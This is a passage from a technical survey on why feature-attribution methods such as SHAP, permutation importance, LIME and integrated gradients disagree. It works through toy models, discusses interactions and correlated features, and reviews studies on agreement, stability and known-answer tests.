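| Drop-column importance, squared error | 0.99 | 0.25 |

SHAP and permutation importance give opposite rankings here because only one of them squares effect sizes by default. They agree if both use absolute sizes or both use squares. Squaring gives great weight to rare, large effects, which a hospital planning its beds may care about more than the small differences between typical patients. With these effect sizes, the default versions disagree when about 0.25% to 2% of patients have the complication.

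### Perfect agreement on a model made of interactions

The model $g=3ab+2cd+ef$ contains only interactions, and its six features are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1. If SHAP reveals $a$ before $b$, the expected prediction doesn't change, because $b$ is as likely to be negative as positive. If it reveals $a$ after $b$, the expected prediction changes by $3ab$. SHAP averages over all orders, so it attributes $3ab/2$ to $a$, which always has a magnitude of 1.5.

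| Score | $a$ and $b$ | $c$ and $d$ | $e$ and $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Drop-column importance, squared error | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Variance of partial dependence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SHAP, permutation importance and drop-column importance rank the features the same way, with a rho of 1 if tied features share their ranks. In a real sample, noise would break the ties at random and rho would average about 0.91, which most analysts would still report as strong agreement.

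Raising $a$ from −1 to 1 increases the output by 6 if $b$ is 1 and decreases it by 6 if $b$ is −1, so a reader who knows only that $a$ is among the most important features can't tell whether raising it will increase the output. The additive model $1.5a+1.5b+c+d+0.5e+0.5f$ has the same mean absolute SHAP scores, but raising $a$ in that model always increases the output.

Partial dependence, in the last row of the table, does show the difference. It fixes one feature at a value, averages the predictions over the whole dataset, and repeats this for other values. The variance of these averages can serve as an importance score. Here the variance is zero for all six features because none has an effect of its own. The first three methods agree because each gives a feature some or all of the credit for its interactions, and the three interactions differ clearly in size.

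### Two copies of one feature

Correlated features can make methods disagree even when a model has no interactions. Suppose an outcome equals $4x+z$, where $x$ and $z$ are independent standard normal variables, and the data contain $x$ twice, as $x_1$ and $x_2$. The models $2x_1+2x_2+z$ and $4x_1+z$ both predict every row perfectly.

SHAP scores can depend on how the software fills in features it treats as unknown. Marginal filling takes their values from any row of the data. Conditional filling takes them only from rows that match the known features, so it never combines $x_1 = 2$ with $x_2 = -1$. Each cell of the table gives the scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $z$, in that order.

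| Score | Model $2x_1+2x_2+z$ | Model $4x_1+z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, squared error | 8, 8, 2 | 32, 0, 2 |
| Drop-column importance, squared error | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal filling | 1.6, 1.6, 0.8 | 3.2, 0, 0.8 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional filling | 1.6, 1.6, 0.8 | 1.6, 1.6, 0.8 |

Drop-column importance is zero for both copies because a retrained model can use the one that remains. Permutation importance is high for any copy that the fitted model uses. For the first model, the two methods give opposite rankings, with a rho of −1. Permutation importance shows which columns this model relies on. Drop-column importance shows which individual columns a data collector could do without, but it doesn't show that dropping both copies would be a serious mistake.

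For the second model, SHAP with marginal filling gives $x_2$ zero attribution because the model doesn't use it, while SHAP with conditional filling gives $x_2$ as much attribution as $x_1$ because it predicts the output just as well.

Ayad and colleagues found a similar contrast in trained models, using the importance scores that tree models compute during fitting. In one of their artificial datasets, the label depended only on the first of two perfectly correlated features. A single decision tree split only on the first feature, giving scores of 1.0 and 0.0, while the many trees in a random forest divided their splits between the two, giving 0.49 and 0.51. Both models classified every case correctly.

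*Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores correlated features as a group because near-duplicate features can split credit or lead to double-counting.

### How methods divide up interactions

These examples show that disagreement need not come from a complex model. There is, however, a body of theory under which it does carry information about the model. The theory starts by splitting a prediction into separate and joint effects:

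$$g(x)=g_\emptyset+\sum_i g_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}g_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

The constant $g_\emptyset$ is the average prediction. The main effect $g_i$ is the average prediction with feature $i$ fixed at its actual value, minus the constant. The pair effect $g_{ij}$ is the average prediction with both features fixed, minus the constant and the two main effects. Larger groups follow the same pattern. Statisticians call this functional decomposition, or functional ANOVA.

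*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses the functional ANOVA decomposition to classify attribution methods by how much of each interaction they credit to a feature. A pure score, such as partial dependence, leaves interactions out. A partial score, such as SHAP, divides each interaction equally among the features involved. A full score, such as permutation importance, credits the whole interaction to each of those features.

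Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, write all of these as one formula. If $\Delta(S)$ is the joint effect of the features in group $S$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi(i)=\Delta(i)+\sum_{S\ni i,\ |S|\ge 2} w_S\,\Delta(S)$$

with $w_S$ equal to 0 for pure scores, $1/|S|$ for partial scores and 1 for full scores. When two methods differ only in $w_S$, subtracting one score from the other cancels $\Delta(i)$ and leaves a weighted sum of interactions. If there are no interactions, the two scores are equal.

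One example is the model $3X_1X_2+X_3+2X_4$, where $X_1$ follows a standard normal distribution and $X_2$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The pure effect of $X_1$ is zero and its full effect is $3x_1x_2$. SHAP with marginal filling assigns $X_1$ half of its full effect.

*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) measures how much partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance disagree. It treats all three as local scores, computes them with marginal filling, and takes the average squared distance between two methods' scores. The paper proves that this distance is zero for an additive model, even if its features are correlated, so a distance above zero proves that the model has interactions.

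For independent features, the distance $D$ has an exact formula. With $\sigma_u^2$ for the variance of the joint effect of the features in group $u$,

$$D=\sum_{|u|\ge2} w(u)\,\sigma_u^2$$

The weight $w(u)$ is $1/|u|$ when comparing partial dependence with SHAP, $|u|$ when comparing partial dependence with permutation importance, and $(|u|-1)^2/|u|$ when comparing SHAP with permutation importance. In the model $3ab+2cd+ef$, the interactions have variances of 9, 4 and 1, totaling 14. Each interaction involves two features, so the weights are $1/2$, $2$ and $1/2$, and the three distances are 7, 28 and 7. SHAP and permutation importance rank that model's features identically, but the distance between their scores is large.

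Laberge and colleagues had to alter two of the methods to prove this. For the global SHAP ranking, they averaged the squares of the scores instead of their absolute values. For permutation importance, they averaged the predictions over many replacement values before computing the error, and measured that error against the model's own predictions. With these versions, all three methods give scores of 0.99 and 0.25 for the hospital model, and the reversal disappears. Analysts who run the standard software don't have that guarantee.

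They also excluded rankings, because guarantees for them are extremely hard to prove. Rank correlation in fact responds quite differently to interactions. Consider another model with independent features that are equally likely to be −1 or 1:

$$g=a+0.99b+0.98c+0.2bd+0.3cd$$

Interactions account for only 4% of the variance of the nearly additive model's predictions. Mean absolute SHAP gives $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ the scores 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.15, while permutation importance under squared error gives them 2.00, 2.04, 2.10 and 0.26. The small interactions reverse the order of the three nearly equal features, so rho is 0.2, compared with 1 for the model made entirely of interactions. But the distance between SHAP and permutation importance is 0.065 for the nearly additive model (2% of its variance) and 7 for the other (50%).

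### How methods fill in missing features

Whether a model has interactions in this sense can depend on how the analyst fills in missing values. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish marginal filling, conditional filling and a single fixed baseline. They prove that marginal and conditional filling give the same decomposition when the features are independent. For a linear model, marginal filling always matches a baseline set at each feature's average.

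Conditional filling can create an interaction in a linear model. One example is $g=x_1+3x_2$, where the two features are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.5. At $x_1=x_2=1$, the prediction is 4. With marginal filling, the main effects are 1 and 3, which add up to the prediction. With conditional filling, knowing that $x_1$ is 1 also raises the expected value of $x_2$ to 0.5, so the main effect of $x_1$ becomes 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Similarly, the main effect of $x_2$ becomes 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. These add up to 6, so the decomposition needs an interaction of −2 to bring the total back to 4.

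| Treatment of interactions | Marginal filling: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Conditional filling: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1, 3 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| Partial (SHAP) | 1, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| Full | 1, 3 | 0.5, 1.5 |

The three treatments agree under marginal filling, as they should for an additive model. They disagree under conditional filling, even though the formula contains no product of features. This disagreement comes from the data, so an analyst would be wrong to take it as a sign that the model is complicated.

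Herbinger and colleagues analyse the difference between the columns of such a table. They show that when two methods differ only in using conditional or marginal filling, the gap between their scores depends on how much the conditional distribution of the missing features differs from the marginal one. In their four-feature model, $X_3$ is −1 or 1, and $X_4$ varies around the value of $X_3$. With marginal filling, the pure effect of $X_4$ is $2x_4$. Conditional filling adds the expected value of $X_3$ given $x_4$. At $x_4=1$, the score is 2 with marginal filling and about 2.76 with conditional filling.

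Marginal and conditional filling can give the same Shapley values even when features are dependent, so Sarpong and Commey's claim that they differ whenever features are dependent is slightly too strong. In the example with two copies of $x$, the model $2x_1+2x_2+z$ has the same SHAP scores either way, because it already gives the two copies equal weight. Agreement between the two versions of SHAP therefore does not prove that the features are independent.

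### Methods as local approximations

Functional decomposition doesn't cover the plain gradient, which involves no missing features. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a framework that includes it. They show that eight attribution methods can all be described as fitting a simple model $h$ to the original model $g$ near an input $x_0$:

$$h^*=\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \mathbb E_{\xi}\,\big[\ell(g,h,x_0,\xi)\big]$$

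Here $\mathcal H$ is the set of linear models, $\xi$ is a random disturbance of the input, and $\ell$ measures how badly $h$ matches $g$ on the disturbed input. The methods differ in the disturbances they use and in whether $h$ must match the model's outputs or its gradients. SmoothGrad adds normally distributed noise to the features and matches gradients. The plain gradient is the limit of SmoothGrad as the noise goes to zero. Integrated gradients scales the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1. LIME and KernelSHAP both switch features on and off at random and match outputs, and differ only in how they weight the combinations.

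Han and colleagues prove that however closely an explanation $h$ matches the model in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least the distance between the model and the nearest member of $\mathcal H$. A curved model therefore has different best explanations in different neighbourhoods.

Gradients and integrated gradients can disagree even when a model has no interactions between features, because a single feature's effect can be curved. Sarpong and Commey give the example $1-e^{-5x}$, which rises steeply from zero and is almost flat by $x=1$. At that point the gradient is 0.034, but integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 gives 0.993. If we add a second feature with a straight-line effect, $0.5z$, and set $z=1$, the gradient ranks $z$ first (0.5 against 0.034), while integrated gradients ranks $x$ first (0.993 against 0.5). Laberge and colleagues'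 three methods would all agree on this model because it is additive.

If the model is linear, its distance from the nearest linear model is zero, and one explanation can be right in every neighbourhood. The opposite rankings of $3a+2b+c$ are consistent with this because Han and colleagues require $g$ and $h$ to take the same inputs. They point out that LIME breaks this rule when it explains a model of continuous features with a model of on-off switches. Both fits are exact, but a switch's weight measures the effect of moving a feature all the way from its baseline, not that of a one-unit change.

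The framework also helps explain why some methods agree on every model. C-LIME, a version of LIME that uses continuous noise, gives the same explanation as SmoothGrad on average. Sarpong and Commey list further cases, including layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction back through a network layer by layer. One common form of it reduces to gradient times input when the network has only ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) and no constant terms. A correlation of 1 between these two methods would then follow from the algebra, however complicated the network was.

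### When disagreement measures interaction

In their July 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey propose that disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function (the rule for what the model predicts when some features are missing), a baseline, a path from the baseline to the input, and a distribution of perturbations. Otherwise, they write, the disagreement reflects differences in these choices.

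The condition rules out many misleading comparisons, such as comparing the gradient with SHAP, but meeting it isn't enough to make global rankings comparable. In the hospital example, the methods could share every item on the list and the rankings would still reverse, because one score uses absolute values and the other uses squares. The quoted remark is too strong. Marginal and conditional SHAP use different value functions, yet for the model $4x_1+z$ their disagreement about $x_2$ shows that the model ignores a feature that carries all the information in $x_1$.

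Combining the condition with the theorems gives a stricter list. A difference between two methods' scores measures interaction when

- both methods score the same output of the same model, for the same cases and in the same units
- both remove features in the same way, either by marginal filling or with the same fixed baseline
- both measure the same thing, such as the prediction itself, its variance or the squared error, and summarise it in the same way
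- sampling noise is negligible
- the methods give different weights to interactions, and otherwise use the same formula.

Any remaining difference then proves that the model has interactions. If the features are also independent and the filling is marginal, the average squared distance equals the weighted sum of interaction variances given above. With conditional filling, the difference may come from correlated features instead.

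Rank correlation is less informative even under these conditions. A rho below 1 still proves that the model has interactions, since the methods would give identical scores for an additive model. But a rho of 1 doesn't rule them out, and the size of rho doesn't show how strong they are.

The experiments in the earlier sections don't meet the conditions. The 2021 benchmark compared performance-based tools with prediction-based ones, and Krishna and colleagues compared gradients with LIME. Interactions may partly explain the low correlations in those studies, but the studies can't show how much they contribute. An analyst could make LIME and KernelSHAP meet the conditions by giving them the same on-off switches and baseline and removing LIME's complexity penalty. Both would then recover the separate effects of an additive model exactly.

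### Explaining a model region by region

If interactions cause disagreement, dividing the data into regions with weaker interactions should reduce it. Laberge and colleagues illustrate this with a model that returns $x_0$ when $x_1$ is at least zero and $x_2$ otherwise, with all features spread evenly between −1 and 1. Over the whole dataset, partial dependence gives $x_1$ an importance of 0, SHAP gives it 0.04 and permutation importance gives it 0.17. Within the region where $x_1$ is at least zero, the model always returns $x_0$, and all three methods agree that only $x_0$ matters.

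Interactions in the same model can also make local scores look odd. At $x_0=0.2$, $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.8$, the prediction is 0.2, and changing $x_2$ alone would not affect it. Yet SHAP gives $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 0.15, −0.15 and 0.20, ranking $x_2$ first. This happens because SHAP also counts orders of revealing the features in which $x_2$ comes before $x_1$, and $x_2$ might matter while $x_1$ is unknown. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel) argues more generally that Shapley values and LIME don't reliably detect locally important features, even with exact computation and independent features.

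Laberge and colleagues find regions automatically by fitting a decision tree whose splits minimise interactions instead of prediction errors. For the switching model, the tree split at $x_1=0.02$, close to the true boundary. They tested the method on six public datasets with random forests and gradient-boosted trees, training 60 models in all.

One of the datasets records hourly bicycle rentals. For a random forest trained on it, permutation importance ranked the working-day feature second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance at all. Every tree fitted to this dataset split first on whether it was a working day. Within the resulting regions, the effect of the hour peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. The methods disagreed about the working-day feature for a simple reason, which is that it changes how the hour affects rentals.

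Smaller regions reduce disagreement even if they are chosen badly. Predictions vary less within a small region, so all the scores shrink, and so do the distances between them. Laberge and colleagues found this with randomly chosen regions, so they also compared their method with ordinary decision trees, which choose regions where the predictions vary as little as possible. The ordinary trees produced the smallest scores, but their trees, which are designed to reduce interactions, produced the smallest disagreements, so shrinkage alone can't account for the improvement.

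Herbinger and colleagues extended the approach to disagreements caused by correlated features. They applied it to the bicycle data with three kinds of model, allowing up to two, four or eight regions. The table gives the disagreement that remained for gradient-boosted trees, as a percentage of the disagreement over the whole dataset.

| Scores compared | Two regions | Four regions | Eight regions |
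|---|---|---|---|
| Full and pure local effects | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Full and pure importance, based on error | 42 | 16 | 6 |
| Conditional and marginal pure effects | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| Conditional and marginal permutation importance | 26 | 6 | 3 |

The results for a random forest and a neural network were similar. But low percentages don't prove that a model divides into a few simple parts. For the smooth interaction $x_1x_2$, with both features varying evenly between −1 and 1, each round of cutting every region in half leaves a quarter of the remaining interaction variance. Two, four and eight regions therefore leave 25%, 6% and 2%, but no finite number of such cuts makes this model additive. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smoothly varying effects may require many regions, which makes the explanation harder to read. Laberge and colleagues accept that a reader must learn what the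 regions are and study a separate ranking for each. For analysts who prefer not to split the dataset, Laberge and colleagues also recommend showing partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance side by side, so that readers can use the differences to detect interactions.

Grouping features is an alternative to dividing the data. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* proves that interactions between groups cause the disagreements when methods score groups of features, such as patches of pixels. Without these interactions, a single explanation would be best on every faithfulness test in the paper. In the model $3ab+2cd+ef$, grouping $a$ with $b$, $c$ with $d$, and $e$ with $f$ removes all interactions between groups. Pure, partial and full scores then all equal $3ab$, $2cd$ and $ef$. The methods agree on how much each pair contributes, but a reader still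 has to learn how $a$ and $b$ combine.

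## Whether agreement shows that an explanation is correct

Schuster and Boge apply the argument that agreement supports an explanation to feature attribution. The argument treats each method as a source of evidence. Suppose a model has ten features and each of two methods identifies the most important one correctly 60% of the time. When a method is wrong, it picks one of the other nine at random. If their errors are independent, both methods are right in 36% of cases and both pick the same wrong feature in fewer than 2%, so a feature that both pick is the right one 95% of the time. If one method copies the other, the figure stays at 60%.

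Two methods can also agree on the wrong feature even when their errors are independent. Suppose each method picks the important feature 60% of the time and otherwise picks another feature that is closely correlated with it. Both methods then pick the wrong feature in 16% of cases, and when they agree, they are right only 69% of the time.

### Counting independent methods

A short calculation shows how many independent methods a group is worth. Suppose the scores of each of $m$ methods equal the true importance plus an error, all errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two methods correlate at $r$. Averaging the methods' scores leaves an error with variance $\sigma^2(1+(m-1)r)/m$. Averaging $m_{\text{eff}}$ methods with independent errors would leave $\sigma^2/m_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

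$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

Six methods whose errors correlate at 0.8 therefore count as 6/5, or 1.2. Adding more methods of the same kind would hardly help, since $m_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 1.25 here. At an error correlation of 0.2, six methods would count as three.

Shared errors raise the agreement between two methods. Let $a$ be the fraction of the variance in each method's scores that comes from the true importance, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two methods' errors. If the errors are unrelated to the true importance, the two methods' scores correlate with each other at $a+r(1-a)$, and each correlates with the true importance at $\sqrt{a}$.

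| Share of variance from the truth | Correlation of errors | Correlation between methods | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |

Two methods that correlate with each other at 0.90 can each correlate with the truth at 0.95 or at 0.71, and two methods with no relation to the truth can still correlate with each other at 0.80. The correlation between the methods depends on both each method's correlation with the truth, $a$, and the correlation between their errors, $r$. An analyst who sees only the correlation between the methods can't separate the two.

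### Correct about the model or about the data

Whether a ranking is wrong depends on what it is meant to describe. Suppose one microphone records a voice plus a background hum, a second records only the hum, and a model has to estimate the voice signal. The voice and hum are independent, and each has variance 1. A good model will subtract the second recording from the first, which recovers the voice exactly. Three measures of importance all rank the first recording higher. Shuffling the first recording raises the squared error by 4, and shuffling the second raises it by 2. Retraining without the first raises the error by 1, and retraining without the second raises it by 0.5. The mean absolute SHAP scores are 1.13 for the first and 0.80 for the second.

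All three methods rank the first recording above the second but still give the second a substantial score. They are correct about the model, which does use the hum. But the hum is not correlated with the voice, so an analyst would be wrong to take its score as evidence of a correlation. Each additional method that agreed would seem to confirm the mistake. Anyone testing whether an explanation is correct therefore needs to specify whether they are comparing it with the model or with the process that generated the data.

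### Agreement as evaluation

In 2019, Jain and Wallace used agreement to judge attention weights as an explanation method. These weights determine how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a text, and many researchers had treated them as explanations. Jain and Wallace found that the weights correlated weakly with two simple attribution methods, and concluded that attention is not explanation. Other researchers then presented higher correlations as evidence that they had improved the attention mechanism.

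In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) called this practice "agreement as evaluation" and checked whether established methods would pass the same test. They compared attention-based explanations with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. They trained a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, the same two kinds of network that Jukić and colleagues later used, three times each on five datasets. Two of the datasets are for judging the sentiment of film reviews, and the other three are for deciding whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions are duplicates. They explained 500 test examples per dataset and measured agreement with Kendall's tau.

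The five attribution methods had an average tau of 0.27 with one another and 0.17 with attention. For DistilBERT, they agreed less with one another (0.11) than with attention (0.17). Anyone who rejects attention because of low agreement would therefore have to reject these established methods too.

The averages leave out two pairs of methods that share most of their calculations. The table includes both pairs, with each figure averaged over the five datasets.

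| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.17 |

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but their average tau over both networks was only 0.28. Each agreed much better with the method whose calculations it uses. Using the same calculations therefore mattered more for agreement than approximating the same values, which is a reason to doubt that the errors of related methods are independent.

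Neely and colleagues conclude from the figure of 0.28 that the two methods are not interchangeable, and add that this does not make either of them wrong. But both methods estimate the same values, so at least one must be wrong wherever they disagree. On single sentences from film reviews, the tau between the two methods for DistilBERT was 0.04, so they ordered about 48% of word pairs differently. Whatever the exact Shapley ranking is, the worse method must on average have put at least 24% of the pairs in the wrong order. Many of those pairs may consist of words that hardly matter, which would make the error less serious for a reader.

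Agreement between two estimates of the same quantity doesn't limit how wrong either one can be, although disagreement does mean that at least one of them is off by some minimum amount.

Neely and colleagues mainly object that evaluating explanations by their agreement assumes a single ideal ranking of features. A ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so many different rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together show that one sentence contradicts another, there may be no fact about which word matters more. Methods that order the two words differently will then agree less, and so look worse than they are.

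They also take the low correlations as evidence against the practice, which is less convincing. Correlations would be low even if there were one right ranking and most of the methods missed it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so the case against the practice depends mainly on the argument that several rankings can be faithful.

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the study, shows that explanations can look alike and still have uncorrelated rankings. For one film-review sentence, almost every method highlights the word "technically", yet the average Kendall's tau is 0.01. Across the whole experiment, Spearman and Pearson correlations gave similar results to Kendall's tau.

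Neely and colleagues recommend checking whether explanations fit human intuition for the task, possibly alongside diagnostic tests. But intuition is a poor test of whether an explanation describes the model. A reviewer who expects a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by their faces might reject a correct explanation showing that it relies on snow.

### Using disagreement to flag cases

Agreement can be useful without measuring quality. This is the best reply to Neely and colleagues, who themselves write that agreement can still be informative, for example about how methods' theoretical properties affect their results in practice. An analyst with thousands of explanations can't check them all, but can compare two methods to choose quickly which explanations to examine.

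Disagreement between methods can be too common to be a useful flag. Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, trained a very accurate random forest (AUC 0.98) to recognise poisonous mushrooms and explained its predictions with SHAP and LIME. The two methods named different top features for 1,527 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms, or 39%. The top two features differed for 70%, so an analyst who flagged every such case would still have to examine most of the poisonous mushrooms.

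Disagreement could also flag the wrong cases, since Jukić and colleagues found some of the lowest agreement on sentences that a model had learned easily. The flag works only if explanations are wrong more often where methods disagree than where they agree. Checking this requires data for which the right explanation is known.

### Agreement of a method with itself

Some disagreement is only noise, and repeated runs of one method show how much. Suppose a method's scores consist of a stable part and random noise that changes with each run. The correlation between two runs, $R$, is then the share of the variance that comes from the stable part. If methods A and B have independent noise, and the stable parts of their scores correlate at $c$, their expected correlation is approximately

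$$\rho_{AB}=c\,\sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

Since $c$ can't exceed 1, the expected correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{R_AR_B}$. If method A correlates at 0.6 with its own reruns and method B at 0.9, this limit is 0.73. An observed correlation of 0.6 between the two methods would then be fairly high, since dividing it by the limit gives an estimate of 0.82 for $c$. The formula applies to Pearson correlations of scores and is only a guide for rank correlations.

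Because of the square root, a noisy method can correlate more strongly with another method than with its own reruns. If its reruns correlate at 0.64, its correlation with a noise-free method can reach 0.80. The LIME explanations described earlier had a rank correlation of 0.944 between reruns, which puts the ceiling at about 0.97, so noise of that size could explain very little disagreement.

In their 2024 stability test, Ribeiro and colleagues measured something close to this on one dataset of eight medical measurements for each of 768 people with or without diabetes. They trained four kinds of model and ranked each model's features with six methods, then exchanged 4%, 6% or 10% of the test cases and correlated the new rankings with the originals. The table shows the average of the three correlations for the three most stable methods.

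| Method | Boosted trees | Neural network | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Skater | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| eXirt | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Dalex, Eli5 and Lofo were even less stable. Ribeiro and colleagues included all three in the 2021 benchmark, so some of its low correlations may come from unstable rankings rather than from any property of the models.

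The test's results can't be used as values of $R$ in the formula, because the test changed the data between runs. If rerunning eXirt on the nearest-neighbour model with unchanged data also gave 0.71, eXirt's agreement with a noise-free method could be at most 0.84. The test also seems to have changed the data more than described. Exchanging 4% of the test cases should lower accuracy by only a few percentage points, but the neural network's accuracy fell from 74% to 57%, and its AUC fell almost to chance.

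SHAP had an advantage in this comparison because it doesn't use the true answers. Any mismatch between patients and their diagnoses would disturb Dalex, Eli5 and Lofo but not SHAP. Perfect stability also doesn't show that a ranking is right, since a method that listed the features in alphabetical order would correlate perfectly with itself on every run.

### Tests with a known answer

Neely and colleagues accept rank correlation as a measure of quality when one of the rankings is the true one. To obtain true explanations, Yalcin and colleagues generated strings of symbols from grammars, which are sets of rules for building them. In their introductory example, a grammar builds eight-digit strings from two-digit blocks, and a string is positive if the same block occurs more than twice. The string 11000000 contains the block 00 three times, so it is positive, and the six zeros are the correct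 explanation. The position of the decisive digits varies between strings, so a classifier can't rely on a fixed set of features.

For the main experiment, they generated datasets of 10,000 strings each from grammars with 20 to 60 rules. They trained random forests and used SHAP and LIME to explain the positive strings that the forests classified correctly. They scored each method by the share of its six or eight top-ranked symbols that belonged to the correct explanation. The table shows how the forests' AUC and the two methods' scores correlated with the number of rules at each string length.

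| Measure | Length 20 | Length 25 | Length 30 | Length 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest's AUC | −0.88 | −0.76 | −0.95 | −0.94 |
| SHAP's score | −0.97 | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.88 |
| LIME's score | −0.92 | −0.91 | −0.53 | −0.45 |

Both methods became less accurate as the grammars became more complex, and SHAP scored 37% higher than LIME on average. The correlations use average scores at each level of complexity, so they give little information about how much individual explanations vary.

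The forests also became less accurate, which makes the result hard to interpret. The correct explanation comes from the grammar, not the forest, so if a forest learned a shortcut that works for most strings, a method that described the shortcut exactly would get a low score. Explaining only correct predictions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a shortcut can also give the right answer.

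Part of the decline may come from the scoring. With strings of 25 symbols, a correct explanation contains at least nine symbols, so random picks would be right at least 36% of the time. In a simple grammar, one rule can produce much of a string, which makes the correct explanation longer and random picks more likely to be right. Scores could therefore fall as rules are added even if the methods became no worse at identifying the correct symbols.

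Yalcin and colleagues did not test whether agreement between SHAP and LIME predicts correctness, although they had both methods' explanations and the right answers for the same strings. Both methods do worse on complex grammars, so their agreement might fall there too, which would make it a rough guide to correctness. But if both tend to pick the same wrong symbols, agreement could stay high while accuracy falls.

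A 2025 study by Ayad and colleagues comes closer to a counterexample. It examined decision trees trained on XOR data and on data where only one feature matters. The three versions of SHAP gave nearly identical explanations, which were also the furthest from the ground truth. Agreement within a family of methods therefore coincided with low correctness, at least as the study defines it. The study did not formally test whether agreement predicts correctness either.

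The paper's definition of true importance does not match what SHAP calculates. For XOR, it assigns each feature an importance of one half because both are necessary. Suppose the first feature is true in half of all cases and the second in 80%, independently. When both are true, the exact SHAP values are −0.4 for the first feature and −0.1 for the second. Every accurate version of SHAP will agree on this uneven split and differ from the assumed truth by the same amount.

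The definition is also doubtful for the datasets in which the label depends only on the first feature. Ayad and colleagues set the second feature's importance equal to its correlation with the first. At a correlation of 0.9, the true scores are therefore 1 and 0.9, even for a decision tree that splits only on the first feature. SHAP with marginal filling gives the second feature a score of zero, which is correct for that tree but counts as a large error under this definition. The example still shows that versions of one method can deviate from a chosen standard in the same way, but it doesn't show that SHAP described the trees badly.

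### What impossibility theorems rule out

Even an exact score can be uninformative about a user's question, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's predicted risk of default. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, any attribution method that is both complete and linear can fail to improve on random guessing when used to test such hypotheses about a model's behaviour. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference value, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and neural networks are easily rich enough for the result to apply.

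Later summaries sometimes misstate the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. For example, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that it proved completeness and linearity cannot coexist. But SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both, and the theorem is about how little the scores of such methods may reveal.

Two models with a single feature illustrate the problem, though they are not the proof. The functions $2x$ and $8x-6x^2$ are both 0 at $x=0$ and 2 at $x=1$. With zero as the reference, any complete method must give the feature a score of 2 at $x=1$ in both models. But a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises the output of $2x$ and lowers that of $8x-6x^2$. SHAP and integrated gradients therefore agree on both models, but their scores don't show which way the output will move.

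The theorem establishes that such methods can fail, but not how often they do. Bilodeau and colleagues report experiments showing that the result applies to neural networks trained on real data. They also prove that brute-force querying of the model can do better than SHAP or integrated gradients. In the one-feature example, evaluating the model at a slightly larger $x$ answers the question. A user with a specific question about a model may therefore learn more from a few well-chosen queries than from adding a third or fourth attribution method.

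### Agreement between models

Low agreement means something different when one method explains several models (cross-model agreement). If two models work differently, correct explanations of them should differ.

In March 2026, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* reported that when models made the same prediction, the rank correlation between two models' SHAP scores was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8%. The five models were four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression, trained on 24 datasets, and each comparison used one test case for which all five made the same prediction. All five agreed on about 68% of test cases and any two could differ on the rest, so these results apply to matching predictions, not to fully equivalent models.

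For some defendants whom both logistic regression and XGBoost, one of the tree ensembles, rated as high risk, prior convictions had the largest attribution in XGBoost and age had the largest in logistic regression. Each explanation may still describe its own model exactly. A defendant who wants to know why a court's system rated them as high risk needs the explanation of the model the court used, even if another model would have produced a different one.

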